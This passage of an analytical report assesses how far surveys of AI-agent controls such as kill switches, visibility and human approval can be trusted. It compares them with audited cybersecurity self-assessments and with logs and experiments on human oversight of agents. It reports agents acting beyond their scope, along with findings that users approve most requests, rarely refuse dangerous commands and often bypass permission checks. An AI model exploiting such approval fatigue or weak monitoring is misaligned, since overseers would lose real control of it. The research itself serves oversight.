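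Okta also reports that the remaining 57% of workers found the policies unclear, hard to find or non-existent. If the question offered a middle answer such as "somewhat clear", that group may include people who understood the policies reasonably well. Counted the same way, 35% of executives would disagree that their own policies were clear. The 22-point gap between workers and executives is still large.

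Okta found that 90% of executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, while 52% of workers had used such tools without approval. Both figures can be right, because an executive may see in the network logs that half her staff use unapproved chatbots. The second figure shows that many workers break the rules, but not whether anyone noticed. It does cast doubt on the belief, held by 95% of executives, that employees use AI responsibly.

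In June the same research firm completed a survey of 306 senior security executives for Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Only 47% were confident that they could identify all the AI agents in their environment. The two surveys covered different mixes of countries, but that can't explain the difference from the earlier survey's 90%, because confidence in that survey was at least 82% in every country. The wording probably explains part of it, since identifying every agent is harder than having good visibility into AI tools. The rest may come from the respondents' jobs. Security executives have to find the agents, so they are more likely to know how often some are missed.

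Surveys by different sponsors can differ even more. Okta found that 95% of executives were confident their organisation could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. But in a survey of 235 security leaders by Cybersecurity Insiders and the identity software vendor Saviynt, 95% doubted they could detect or contain the misuse of agents, according to Dataconomy.

Gravitee's full report combines answers from executives and technical staff. SidClaw's *88% of orgs had AI agent incidents* reports that 82% of the executives trusted their policies to prevent unauthorised actions, but only 14.4% of organisations had deployed agents with full approval from security or IT. SidClaw, which sells software for approving agents' actions, also compares the 82% with the 88% of organisations that had incidents and concludes that the two figures "don't make sense together".

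The 82% and 88% figures can both be right. Some of the incidents were only suspected, and a company may have improved its policies after a real one. The 82% is also a share of executives, while the 88% is a share of organisations. The low rate of full approval is a better reason for doubt, though a sensible policy might require full approval only for risky agents.

When two groups disagree about the same fact, at least one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, or how far either answer is from the truth. Even the people closest to the technology can be wrong. In the online shop, an engineer may know that the off switch is broken when the manager does not. But the manager may know that the bank can freeze all refunds within a minute, which nobody has told the engineer. Motives don't show who is right either, because they can bias answers in both directions. An executive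 may want her company to look well run, while a security chief who wants a bigger budget has a reason to stress what is missing.

Looking for contradictions within one person's answers avoids some of these problems. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 68% of the 418 respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, and 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. At least half must therefore have reported both (68 + 82 − 100 = 50). The Alliance treats this as a contradiction, and for some respondents it probably is, particularly among the 41% who had made such discoveries several times. Others may have found the agents because they had just bought a good tool for finding them, which would justify their confidence.

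Okta's survey of security chiefs classed organisations as "advanced" if their chief said they had automated, real-time access controls for all human and AI identities. Only 50% of these organisations could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes. It is hard to see why a company with such controls would need longer, unless "real-time" refers to granting access rather than withdrawing it. Some chiefs may have chosen the description that sounded closest to their plans, as some of Kiteworks' respondents appear to have done when they reported forwarding logs they did not generate.

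### The arithmetic of false answers

How much false answers distort a survey depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of organisations with a control that say they have it. The false-yes rate is the share of organisations without the control that say they have it. Together they determine the result:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + false-yes rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose 35% of organisations can stop their agents, the sensitivity is 95% and the false-yes rate is 40%. In a survey of 1,000 organisations, 350 can stop their agents, and about 333 of them say so. Another 650 can't, but 260 of them say that they can. The survey reports

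0.95 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.59

or 59%, and 44% of the organisations that said yes are wrong. These rates are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either of them for agent controls. The next table shows what a survey would report with other true shares and a lower false-yes rate, keeping the sensitivity at 95%.

| True share | Survey result if 10% of those without the control say yes | Survey result if 40% do |
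|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 46% |
| 35% | 40% | 59% |
| 60% | 61% | 73% |
| 80% | 78% | 84% |

False answers distort the survey result most when few organisations have the control, because more of them can then wrongly claim it. They can also make progress look smaller than it is. With a false-yes rate of 40%, a rise in the true share from 10% to 60% would raise the survey result only from 46% to 73%. When nearly everyone has the control, the few who wrongly say no can outnumber those who wrongly say yes, which is why one result in the last row is slightly too low.

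To estimate the true share from a survey result, the formula can be rearranged:

true share = (observed share − false-yes rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-yes rate)

EY's 65% for halting an agent or revoking its access is compatible with a wide range of true shares. Assuming that 95% of respondents with this control report having it, the true share would be about 65% if 10% of those without it also report having it, 45% if 40% do, and 14% if 60% do.

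Low survey results limit the possible overstatement more than high ones do. If organisations with a control are at least as likely to say yes as those without it, the false-yes rate (the share of organisations without the control that say yes) can't be higher than the survey result. The rate is therefore at most 17.5% among Salt Security's respondents for automatic stopping and at most 30% among Kiteworks' for a documented kill switch, both below the illustrative 40%. Those two questions were fairly specific, which may have left less room for wishful answers. EY's result only limits the rate to 65%.

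The formula assumes that everyone answers yes or no. Letting unsure respondents choose "don't know" may remove many false yeses, but also some true ones.

### Why incident counts can be too low or too high

A company with no record of incidents may have safe agents, or it may not be watching them. The 26% of organisations in EY's US poll that could not detect unauthorised agents would probably also miss much of what those agents did. Even when someone notices an incident, the survey respondent may not have heard about it or may have forgotten it.

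Other errors push the count up. Respondents sometimes remember an event as more recent than it was, which Adams and colleagues call telescoping. They can then report an incident from 15 months ago when asked about the past 12. Many surveys, including Gravitee's, also count suspected incidents. In a March survey by EY (2026), 45% of technology executives reported a "confirmed or suspected" leak of sensitive data caused by employees using unauthorised AI tools.

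Some surveys' definitions of an incident include events that did no harm. Okta's survey counted AI-related security issues and close calls together, and 58% of respondents reported at least one. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security covered only incidents related to agents, and no respondent reported an incident without material business impact. Okta's definition seems broader in both respects, which should raise its rate, but the rate was lower than the Alliance's 65%. The Alliance surveyed IT and security professionals, who may hear about more incidents than the senior executives Okta surveyed.

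Better monitoring can therefore make a company look worse. Suppose 60 of 100 companies have an incident in one year but only half of those notice it, so 30 report one. The next year, all 100 improve their monitoring and controls. Only 50 have an incident, but 90% of those notice it, so 45 report one. Reported incidents would rise by half even though actual incidents fell by a sixth.

The same effect complicates a finding by AvePoint, which sells data security software. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that more than four in five organisations were confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data, and that between 62% and 72% of the confident ones had experienced such access involving AI. AvePoint calls this a paradox and suggests that the confidence is misplaced, but the report doesn't give the incident rate among organisations that were not confident. If that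 rate were 90%, the confident organisations would have good reason to feel safer, whereas a rate of 40% could mean either that they were overconfident or that only they were looking for incidents.

Active checks also find problems that would otherwise stay hidden. Neely reports that in EY's US poll, 92% of organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems. Organisations that never held a review would know of fewer problems to report in a survey, however many their agents actually had.

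## What happened when cybersecurity self-assessments were checked?

Organisations rated their own cybersecurity long before anyone surveyed them about AI agents. In some cases, an outsider later examined the same defences, so we can see how accurate the ratings were.

Many self-ratings are maturity surveys. An organisation may mark each control on a list as present or absent, as respondents did for Kiteworks' index of 11 controls. Or it may rate its security on a scale, often with five levels from "ad hoc" to "optimised". If the online shop were at the ad hoc level, its staff would improvise whenever the refund agent misbehaved. In the middle of the scale, they would follow the same written procedure every time. At the optimised level, they would also record how long each stop took and use the results to improve the procedure.

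### How US defence contractors score themselves

The best-documented case comes from the US Department of Defense (DoD). The DoD relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO. Many of these companies store sensitive but unclassified government information. Since 2016, the DoD has required those that do to meet 110 security requirements, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes as NIST SP 800-171.

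A contractor that assesses itself starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement it does not meet:

score = 110 − total weight of the unmet requirements

The weights add up to 313, so a contractor that meets none of the requirements scores −203. A score of zero means that the contractor has lost 110 of the 313 points, or 35%. RADICL's *What is SPRS*, a guide from a company that sells security services to contractors, warns that zero does not mean baseline compliance.

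Partly meeting a requirement usually earns no points. A contractor that enforces its password rules on 95 of its 100 computers loses as many points as one that enforces them on none. According to Peerless, which helps contractors with their scores, the DoD gives partial credit for only two requirements. One is multifactor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity with something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. A contractor could therefore badly overstate its score just by giving itself credit for controls that are nearly finished.

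The DoD never treated these scores as reliable. Slides from its Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC, 2020) describe three kinds of assessment. In a "basic" assessment, the contractor scores itself. In a "medium" one, government assessors also read the contractor's documents and discuss them with staff. In a "high" one, they watch employees at work to check whether the controls are effective. According to a summary of the method by the consultancy ITG, a basic score carries low confidence because the contractor produces it.

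### What the inspectors found

In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked for an audit of how well contractors protected controlled unclassified information. For the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), auditors picked 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17, mostly because the contracts had expired or the companies held no such information on their own systems. They added one contractor from an earlier audit to the remaining nine. For one of these ten, the report discusses only a security incident, so the results for controls cover nine companies.

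| Control | Contractors that lacked it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Locking accounts after inactivity or failed logins | 8 |
| Multifactor authentication | 7 in the summary, 9 in the text |
| Strong passwords | 7 |
| Fixing known vulnerabilities promptly | 6 |
| Protecting information on removable media | 6 |
| Producing and reviewing reports of system activity | 3 |
| Limiting access to what each user's job requires | 3 |

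All nine contractors had agreed in their contracts to meet the NIST requirements. Most of the missing controls were ordinary and inexpensive, and contractors could have found many of the gaps by checking their own settings.

The auditors recorded some of the reasons contractors gave for not using multifactor authentication. One contractor's system administrator said it was a financial hardship for small businesses and believed it was not standard among them. Officials at another thought they did not need it because the building had strong physical security. These people knew what their systems did, but followed their own judgement instead of the requirement. Someone who thinks this way could confidently answer "yes" to a general question about adequate security. A third contractor turned on multifactor authentication during the audit.

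The summary and text may give different figures for multifactor authentication because some contractors had only partly deployed it. According to the text, two contractors did not use it and seven used it on only some workstations, so the summary's figure of seven could include only the second group. Even auditors with access to the systems can produce two figures for one control if they do not decide how to count partial coverage.

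The sample was small and not random, so the results do not show what share of all contractors lacked a control. The auditors also did not compare their findings with submitted scores; the rule requiring contractors to report scores took effect only in November 2020. The auditors did find that DoD contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements, and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. In a later audit of research contractors, the DoD Inspector General found similar gaps, including five contractors that did not use automated controls to restrict removable media, and again blamed the lack of verification.

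John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency, the part of the DoD that runs DIBCAC, gave a broader figure. According to PubKGroup, which covers government contracting, he said that only 25% of the companies his agency had assessed over the previous few years complied with NIST SP 800-171. The other 75% had not necessarily given false answers, because a contractor that met 109 of the 110 requirements and honestly reported the missing one would still have been noncompliant.

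### From 104 to −142

The DoD's contract rules let the government post the results of its medium and high assessments in the same database as contractors' own scores (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). An analyst with access could match the two for each contractor and calculate how much contractors overstate their scores on average. The public mostly learns about individual gaps through lawsuits.

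The best-known case involves MORSECORP, a contractor for the US Army and Air Force. According to the Department of Justice, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

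By reporting a score of 104, the company claimed to have lost only 6 points, perhaps for two requirements worth 3 points each. By the consultant's score, it had lost 252 of the 313 points it could lose. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) reports that the consultant also found the company had failed to implement 78% of the required measures, or about 86 of the 110. The average loss was therefore 2.9 points per missing measure, close to the average weight of all the requirements (313 ÷ 110 ≈ 2.8). The two findings are consistent, and the low score did not come from missing a few heavily weighted items.

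The two scores are eighteen months apart, but a company is unlikely to dismantle about three-quarters of its security in that time. Some of the gap may come from the rule on partial credit, since many of the 86 measures could have been partly implemented. MORSECORP also admitted that for three years it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. Without one, whoever calculated the score of 104 would have struggled to get it right.

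According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), this was the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to promptly update its self-assessed score after receiving a lower one from outside. Besides overrating itself, the company left the higher score in place for nearly a year after learning of the much lower one. Foley & Lardner notes that the settlement mentions no breach of the information, so a company with a very low score can go years without a known incident.

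The MORSECORP case does not show how much the typical contractor exaggerates. Cases reach the Department of Justice because someone noticed a problem, often an insider with a reason to report it, and prosecutors then choose which ones to pursue. According to a DTC article on the rules for contractors, the whistleblower in this case received $851,000, and a former chief information officer brought the complaint that led Pennsylvania State University to pay $1.25 million. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) lists MORSECORP as only the ninth settlement since the department began its cybersecurity fraud initiative in 2021, and the third about the NIST controls, which is too few to estimate an average error.

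Security vendors see more contractors, but their samples are no more representative. RADICL says new clients average well below 50 on its first assessment, and that the gap between submitted and assessed scores is often significant. Peerless says most first assessments give a negative score. Contractors that hire such firms probably have weaker security than the rest, and both firms benefit if contractors doubt their own scores.

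### Outside assessment, introduced and then suspended

The DoD responded to the 2019 audit by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which GAO describes as a way to confirm that contractors meet requirements they already had. Under the 2024 version, companies with the least sensitive information still assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Companies that handle sensitive defence information need an accredited outside organisation to assess them against all 110 requirements every three years. For the most critical information, DIBCAC itself checks a further 24 requirements. It also assesses the outside assessors, according to its parent agency, DCMA.

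The first phase, which requires only self-assessments, began in November 2025. Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement on 10 November 2026, but on 13 July the department suspended that phase. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* that self-assessments would remain. The office of the department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) says it will also carry out "select government-led assessments" during the 60-day review. For most contractors, the system therefore relies on self-assessments again, with a legal penalty for knowingly false ones.

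Cost was one reason for the suspension. GAO reports a DoD estimate of about $4,000 to $118,000, depending on the type of assessment. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration figure of up to $593,800 for a small firm. The two estimates may not cover the same things. The cost of installing controls that a contractor should have had since 2016 is easily mistaken for a cost of the assessment.

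Another concern was whether there were enough outside assessors. They had issued about 1,600 middle-level certificates by June 2026, according to PreVeil, a vendor of secure email and file storage. That is less than 1% of the DoD's roughly 200,000 suppliers, many of which will never need one. GAO had warned in March that the department had not planned for a shortage of assessors.

The department then asked industry for comments. One question, listed by the SBA Office of Advocacy, was whether companies' self-assessments had improved their security or were "performed only for compliance purposes". SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports more than 1,100 responses, with over half in favour of the pause. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems, puts the count at 997, including 509 from defence companies. Respondents volunteered, and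 many had money at stake, so the majority for the pause does not measure opinion among contractors. The Cyber AB, the accreditation body for the assessors, defended its system but supported reducing "inconsistent conformity interpretations". Such inconsistency matters because an outside score is a poor check on a self-assessment if another assessor would have given a different one.

In October the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). According to Hive Systems, the changes included clearer guidance for assessors and a possible restart of outside assessments on a narrower scale, but none had been approved by 30 October.

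### Higher scores, less confidence

CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defence contractors, surveys them every year about their scores. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that the average among 302 contractors rose from +33 in 2025 to +51 in 2026. Contractors had therefore lost an average of 59 points, down from 77. At the average weight per requirement, that is about 21 unmet requirements, down from 27.

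These averages are far below 110, so contractors are willing to report a poor score, at least to a survey firm, even though they want to win contracts. A long list of specific requirements probably helps, because it is harder for contractors to convince themselves that 110 separate controls are in place than to agree that their security is generally good.

Over the same period, the share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. The suspension of outside assessments, which Poireault mentions alongside this fall, can't explain it, because the interviews took place in May, two months before the suspension. Contractors still expected outsiders to check their scores from November, and some may have looked more closely and discovered how much they had been guessing. If so, the fall in confidence is good news about the scores, because the people who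 calculated them had become more careful.

In a second survey, Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, 96% of respondents were confident that their score would stand up to scrutiny. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the results of the two surveys as consistent, but Kiteworks' 96% and CyberSheath's 65% are not obviously consistent. CyberSheath's figure excludes people who were only somewhat confident, and Kiteworks' may include them.

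Kiteworks contrasts its 96% with the 29% of contractors that had both a current score on file and a platform approved under FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for vetting cloud services. Kiteworks, which sells such a platform, calls this combination the evidence for the contractors' claims. But an approved platform does not prove that a company locks its accounts or fixes its vulnerabilities, and a company could do both without one.

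Outside assessment results are a better test of confidence. In a contractor survey covered by MeriTalk, 63% of those that had undergone an outside assessment said they had passed at the first attempt. Nearly all of them had paid for help beforehand, and companies are unlikely to book an assessment they expect to fail. If the other 37% thought they were ready, more than a third of the assessed contractors were wrong despite this preparation. These results are still self-reported and cover only companies that sought assessment early.

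### Governments that rate themselves

The UK government also introduced independent checks of its own departments' self-assessments, and has so far kept them. Departments used to report on their cyber security through an annual self-assessment, the Departmental Security Health Check. In 2023 the government replaced the cyber security part of the Health Check with GovAssure. Departments still rate their critical systems first, against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, but an independent reviewer then examines the evidence for each rating.

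The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reported the first results. Reviewers had assessed 58 critical IT systems and found significant gaps. Several fundamental controls were at low levels of maturity, including knowing which equipment and software a department had, monitoring systems for attacks, and planning how to respond. Surveys about AI agents ask about similar controls. In its Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026, the government accepted that it would miss its target of making every public body resilient to known attack methods by 2030.

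GovAssure shows that the systems were weak, but not that departments had lied about them, because the old health check used different questions and the 58 systems were chosen for their importance, not at random. However, each department now rates its own systems before the reviewer rates them on the same framework. Comparing the two ratings would directly measure how much departments overrate their systems.

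Under the US Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), federal agencies report their progress against cybersecurity targets each year. Each agency's inspector general, who is independent of its management, must also send a separate annual evaluation to the White House budget office, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Summary of Reports Issued Regarding Department of Defense Cybersecurity*. The inspectors general use a five-level maturity scale and generally treat the fourth level, "managed and measurable", as effective.

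Agencies' accounts of their own cybersecurity can differ greatly from inspectors' ratings. GAO reported in January 2022 that more agencies said they were meeting targets for detecting incidents and managing access. But inspectors general rated the security programmes of only seven of 23 large civilian agencies as effective for the 2020 financial year.

Most of this difference could arise without false reports. An agency can meet its target for the share of staff who log in with a smart card and still fall short on planning or training. An agency that consistently follows all its policies but does not measure how well they work reaches only the third level, so it is rated "not effective". Treating the seven out of 23 as the share of agencies that tell the truth would confuse two different measures, like comparing a manual stop with an automatic one.

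### What insurers learn from questionnaires

Companies that apply for cyber insurance also describe their own controls, and insurers later find out which of them make a claim. Researchers can use the claims to test whether the answers contain any useful information.

In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), Marsh McLennan, the parent company of a large insurance broker, matched security questionnaires completed by US and Canadian organisations with records of cyber claims. For each control, it compared how often organisations with and without that control had suffered an incident. The strongest predictor was hardening, which means configuring systems to remove unnecessary ways in. Organisations that reported hardening were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Those that reported promptly patching serious vulnerabilities were about half as likely to have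 one.

If respondents had answered at random, there would be no such pattern, so their answers must carry some signal. False answers would in fact tend to hide part of it. Suppose half of 100 firms have a control that cuts the chance of a claim from 15% to 5%. With the error rates from the earlier example, 95% of those with the control and 40% of those without it say yes:

- Of the 67.5 firms that say yes, 47.5 have the control and 20 do not, and about 8.0% of them make a claim.
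- Of the 32.5 that say no, 2.5 have the control and 30 do not, and about 14.2% make a claim.

The control actually makes a claim three times less likely, but the questionnaire answers make it look only 1.8 times less likely. A researcher would still notice the effect.

Marsh McLennan found that multifactor authentication had a measurable benefit only when an organisation used it for all critical and sensitive data, all remote logins and all administrator accounts. Organisations that did this were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Partial deployment predicted little, presumably because attackers look for unprotected logins. Partial control of AI agents has the same weakness, since an off switch that works on nine of a company's ten agents doesn't help if the tenth misbehaves.

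The analysis does not prove that the controls prevented the claims. Well-run companies are more likely to harden their systems, but they are also more likely to train their staff and keep backups, which may reduce claims too. The respondents also had more reason to answer accurately than people filling in an anonymous survey, because a company can lose its insurance cover for giving a false answer.

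When International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied for an insurance policy from Travelers, it stated that it required multifactor authentication for administrators' access. In May 2022, it suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers investigated and alleged in court that the company had used multifactor authentication only for its firewall, not for its servers or other systems. Within weeks of the lawsuit, the two sides agreed to treat the policy as though it had never existed.

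No court decided whether the company had lied or misunderstood the form. An executive who knew the company had bought multifactor authentication might have signed the form without asking where it was switched on. Like the MORSECORP case, this one became public because something went wrong. Insurers have no reason to sue customers whose answers were correct, or to investigate most of those who never make a claim.

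Other research has found that companies with more security report more incidents. Woods and Böhme reviewed this literature in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021) and concluded that such results are usually misleading because simple comparisons ignore how exposed a company is to attack. For example, a bank has more security controls than a bakery, but it also attracts more criminals.

The effect can even reverse the result. Suppose a control halves the risk of an incident, from 40% to 20% at large firms and from 10% to 5% at small ones. If 80 of 100 large firms have the control but only 20 of 100 small ones do, then 17 of the 100 firms with it have an incident (16 large and 1 small), compared with 16 of the 100 without it (8 large and 8 small). The control appears slightly harmful even though it protects both kinds of firm. It would appear more harmful still if the firms with the control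 were also better at detecting incidents.

A survey sponsor could easily make this mistake with agents by comparing incident rates at companies with and without a kill switch. Companies that run hundreds of agents have more reason to build a kill switch, but they also have more agents that can go wrong.

### Interviews instead of self-scoring

In the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), trained assessors examine how companies make their software secure, so the companies don't have to judge whether they are "mature". The assessors interview the person in charge of software security and members of the team, then record which of more than 100 activities they have observed. BSIMM began with a study of nine firms in 2008. The software security company Black Duck now runs it, and each recent edition has included more than 100 firms.

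One advantage is that the same small group applies the definitions everywhere. If the shop's manager told an assessor that she reviews the refund agent's work, the assessor could ask who reads the log, how often, and what happened the last time something looked wrong. A vague answer would earn no credit. This resembles the World Management Survey, except that here the interviewees know what the assessor is scoring.

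BSIMM is still a record of what people say in interviews, supported by whatever material they show. It counts whether a company carries out an activity, not whether the activity makes the software safer. Its members also aren't typical, because they choose to take part and a company with no software security team would have nobody to interview. BSIMM presents its results as a description of what its members do, so an above-average score shows only that a company does more than the average member, and some members may be doing too little.

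### How far the comparison with agents goes

The checked cybersecurity ratings are good reason to expect that surveys of agent controls overstate those controls somewhat, but we can't use them to calculate a correction. Defence contractors could lose business by admitting a gap, so people answering anonymous surveys should be less likely to exaggerate deliberately. But they are probably more likely not to know the answer, because a contractor has a list of 110 requirements and can spend weeks on its score, while a manager answering a survey may have half a minute to decide whether her company can stop an agent.

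The comparison also suggests that a yes to "Can you stop every agent with access to payments?" deserves more trust than a yes to "Do you have a kill switch?", because the NIST scoring rules and the insurance data both show how misleading partial coverage can be.

Controls on AI agents are harder to check than controls on ordinary IT systems. By 2026, the NIST requirements had been in DoD contracts for a decade, and assessors still interpreted them inconsistently. Controls for agents are newer, and no list of them is as settled. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether cancelling an agent's credentials counts as stopping it, particularly if the agent can still finish its current task.

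Agents also change faster. SC Media reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants CMMC to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time. That objection would be much stronger for agents. If a company's agents doubled in number every six months, as Gravitee believes they do across large firms, it would have 64 times as many after three years, and a certificate issued at the start would cover less than 2% of them. Even those could be running on a newer model or have access to tools added since the assessment.

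Agents are easier to check in one respect. An assessor needs days to work through the 110 cybersecurity requirements, many of which concern policies and records. But she could find out whether the shop can stop its refund agent by asking the engineer on duty to do it, preferably on a test copy, and watching what happens to the refunds.

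## How do survey answers compare with logs, documents and in-depth studies?

Nobody seems to have watched engineers stop agents at many companies. Researchers have instead used logs, published documents, long interviews and audits.

In the online shop, the company that supplies the AI model behind the refund agent has logs of what the agent does on its platform, including when a person intervenes there. Those logs don't cover the supervisor's daily refund checks, which she does every afternoon in another program. The agent's developer may describe a stop button in the manual, but the manual won't show whether anyone at the shop knows where the button is. In an interview, the supervisor can explain why she no longer reads every approval request, though the researcher can't confirm her account from the interview alone. An auditor can test a single claim, such as that the payment system blocks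 a second refund on the same order. That takes much longer than a questionnaire, so auditors usually cover few organisations.

### How often is a person involved?

Anthropic develops the Claude models and can see how customers' agents use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single action by an agent, such as running code or sending a message. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data, so they had Claude classify it.

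About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in the sample.

Anthropic's figures probably overstate human involvement. When the researchers tested the method, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human, but it sometimes found one who wasn't there. For example, a transcript may contain a customer's message that the agent is only moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its figures as upper bounds, but they cover only the involvement recorded in its logs. An Anthropic customer may have staff who review the agent's work elsewhere.

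Anthropic's 73% is also a share of tool calls, not of agents or companies. If a developer watches a coding agent that makes 900 calls in a day, while ten refund agents make ten calls each with nobody watching, a human oversees 90% of the calls but only one of the 11 agents. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, so busy, closely watched coding agents could easily have raised the figure.

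People were involved less often when the work was harder. They were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

A study of people who build agents found similar results. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025, focusing on the 86 whose systems were in production or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. Among the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The interviewed teams often kept their agents simple because they found simple agents more reliable.

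Pan and colleagues also report that 74% depended primarily on human evaluation to judge whether an agent's work was good enough. This figure is not the share of agent actions that a person approved.

Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through agent-building events, an online course and their own professional networks. Every question was optional, and some of the published results are based on only 53 to 69 answers. They warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is, and are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems.

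In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 77% of organisations required human review for most tasks or for higher-risk ones. That is close to the 73% of tool calls and the 68% of agents, but this is partly a coincidence, since the three figures measure different things. Together they still make it likely that people were somewhere in the process for most agents around the end of 2025.

### From approving to interrupting

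Anthropic has more detailed logs for Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it can follow whole sessions. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to approving everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share was over 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

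The interruption rate doesn't establish this, though it is plausible. An agent that no longer waits for approval may do more in each turn. If new users' turns contained ten actions on average and experienced users' turns contained 30, interruptions would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 per 100 actions even though the rate per turn nearly doubled. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

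Most interruptions are for reasons other than an emergency. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed.

Still, each interruption records somebody stopping an agent, which is better evidence than a manager's belief that she could stop one. But stopping an agent is easy for a developer who has it open on her screen and needs nobody's permission. The shop's refund agent may be running at three in the morning with nobody watching.

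### Does anyone read the requests?

A person's ability to refuse an action gives no protection if they approve everything without looking. Anthropic's figures on approval requests suggest that many users come close to this. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the full plans that Claude Code proposed.

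The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% deserved refusal. People may reject plans more often than commands because there are more ways to dislike a plan.

Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure how often people refuse dangerous requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced an approval request with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests.

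The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's files are at risk. However, they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The rate in ordinary work could be well above or below 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher for approval to be a dependable control.

Many users have also turned off permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some time either started a session this way or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Some of these users may be working in an isolated environment, where a mistake does little harm.

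Anthropic was reporting on its own product throughout. It benefits if customers let Claude work for longer without stopping it, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. It published the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions, and conceded that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

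An experiment by Yan offers some support. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes that result alongside its own study of how software practitioners handle permission requests.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this is more than carelessness, because reliable oversight takes concentration and skill, and both fade when a system usually works well and the overseer has little to do except click. They draw on earlier research on automation and present no new measurements, but their argument fits the decline from 17% to 5% within a session.

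### What developers say about their own oversight

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. At least ten people said both (74 + 43 − 107). Both answers can be true, because someone may watch an agent closely on a live system and ignore it while it writes tests.

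The 69% also doesn't conflict with Anthropic's interruption rate of 5% to 9% of turns, because a developer who interrupts 9% of turns can truthfully say that she interrupts agents.

What respondents say about reading permission requests is harder to reconcile with what the testers did. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. If all the careful readers refused clearly dangerous commands, at least 48% of such commands would be stopped, but only 13.6% were. The samples and settings differ, but respondents probably also overestimate how careful they are, as doctors did when researchers compared their answers with medical records. A third of respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time.

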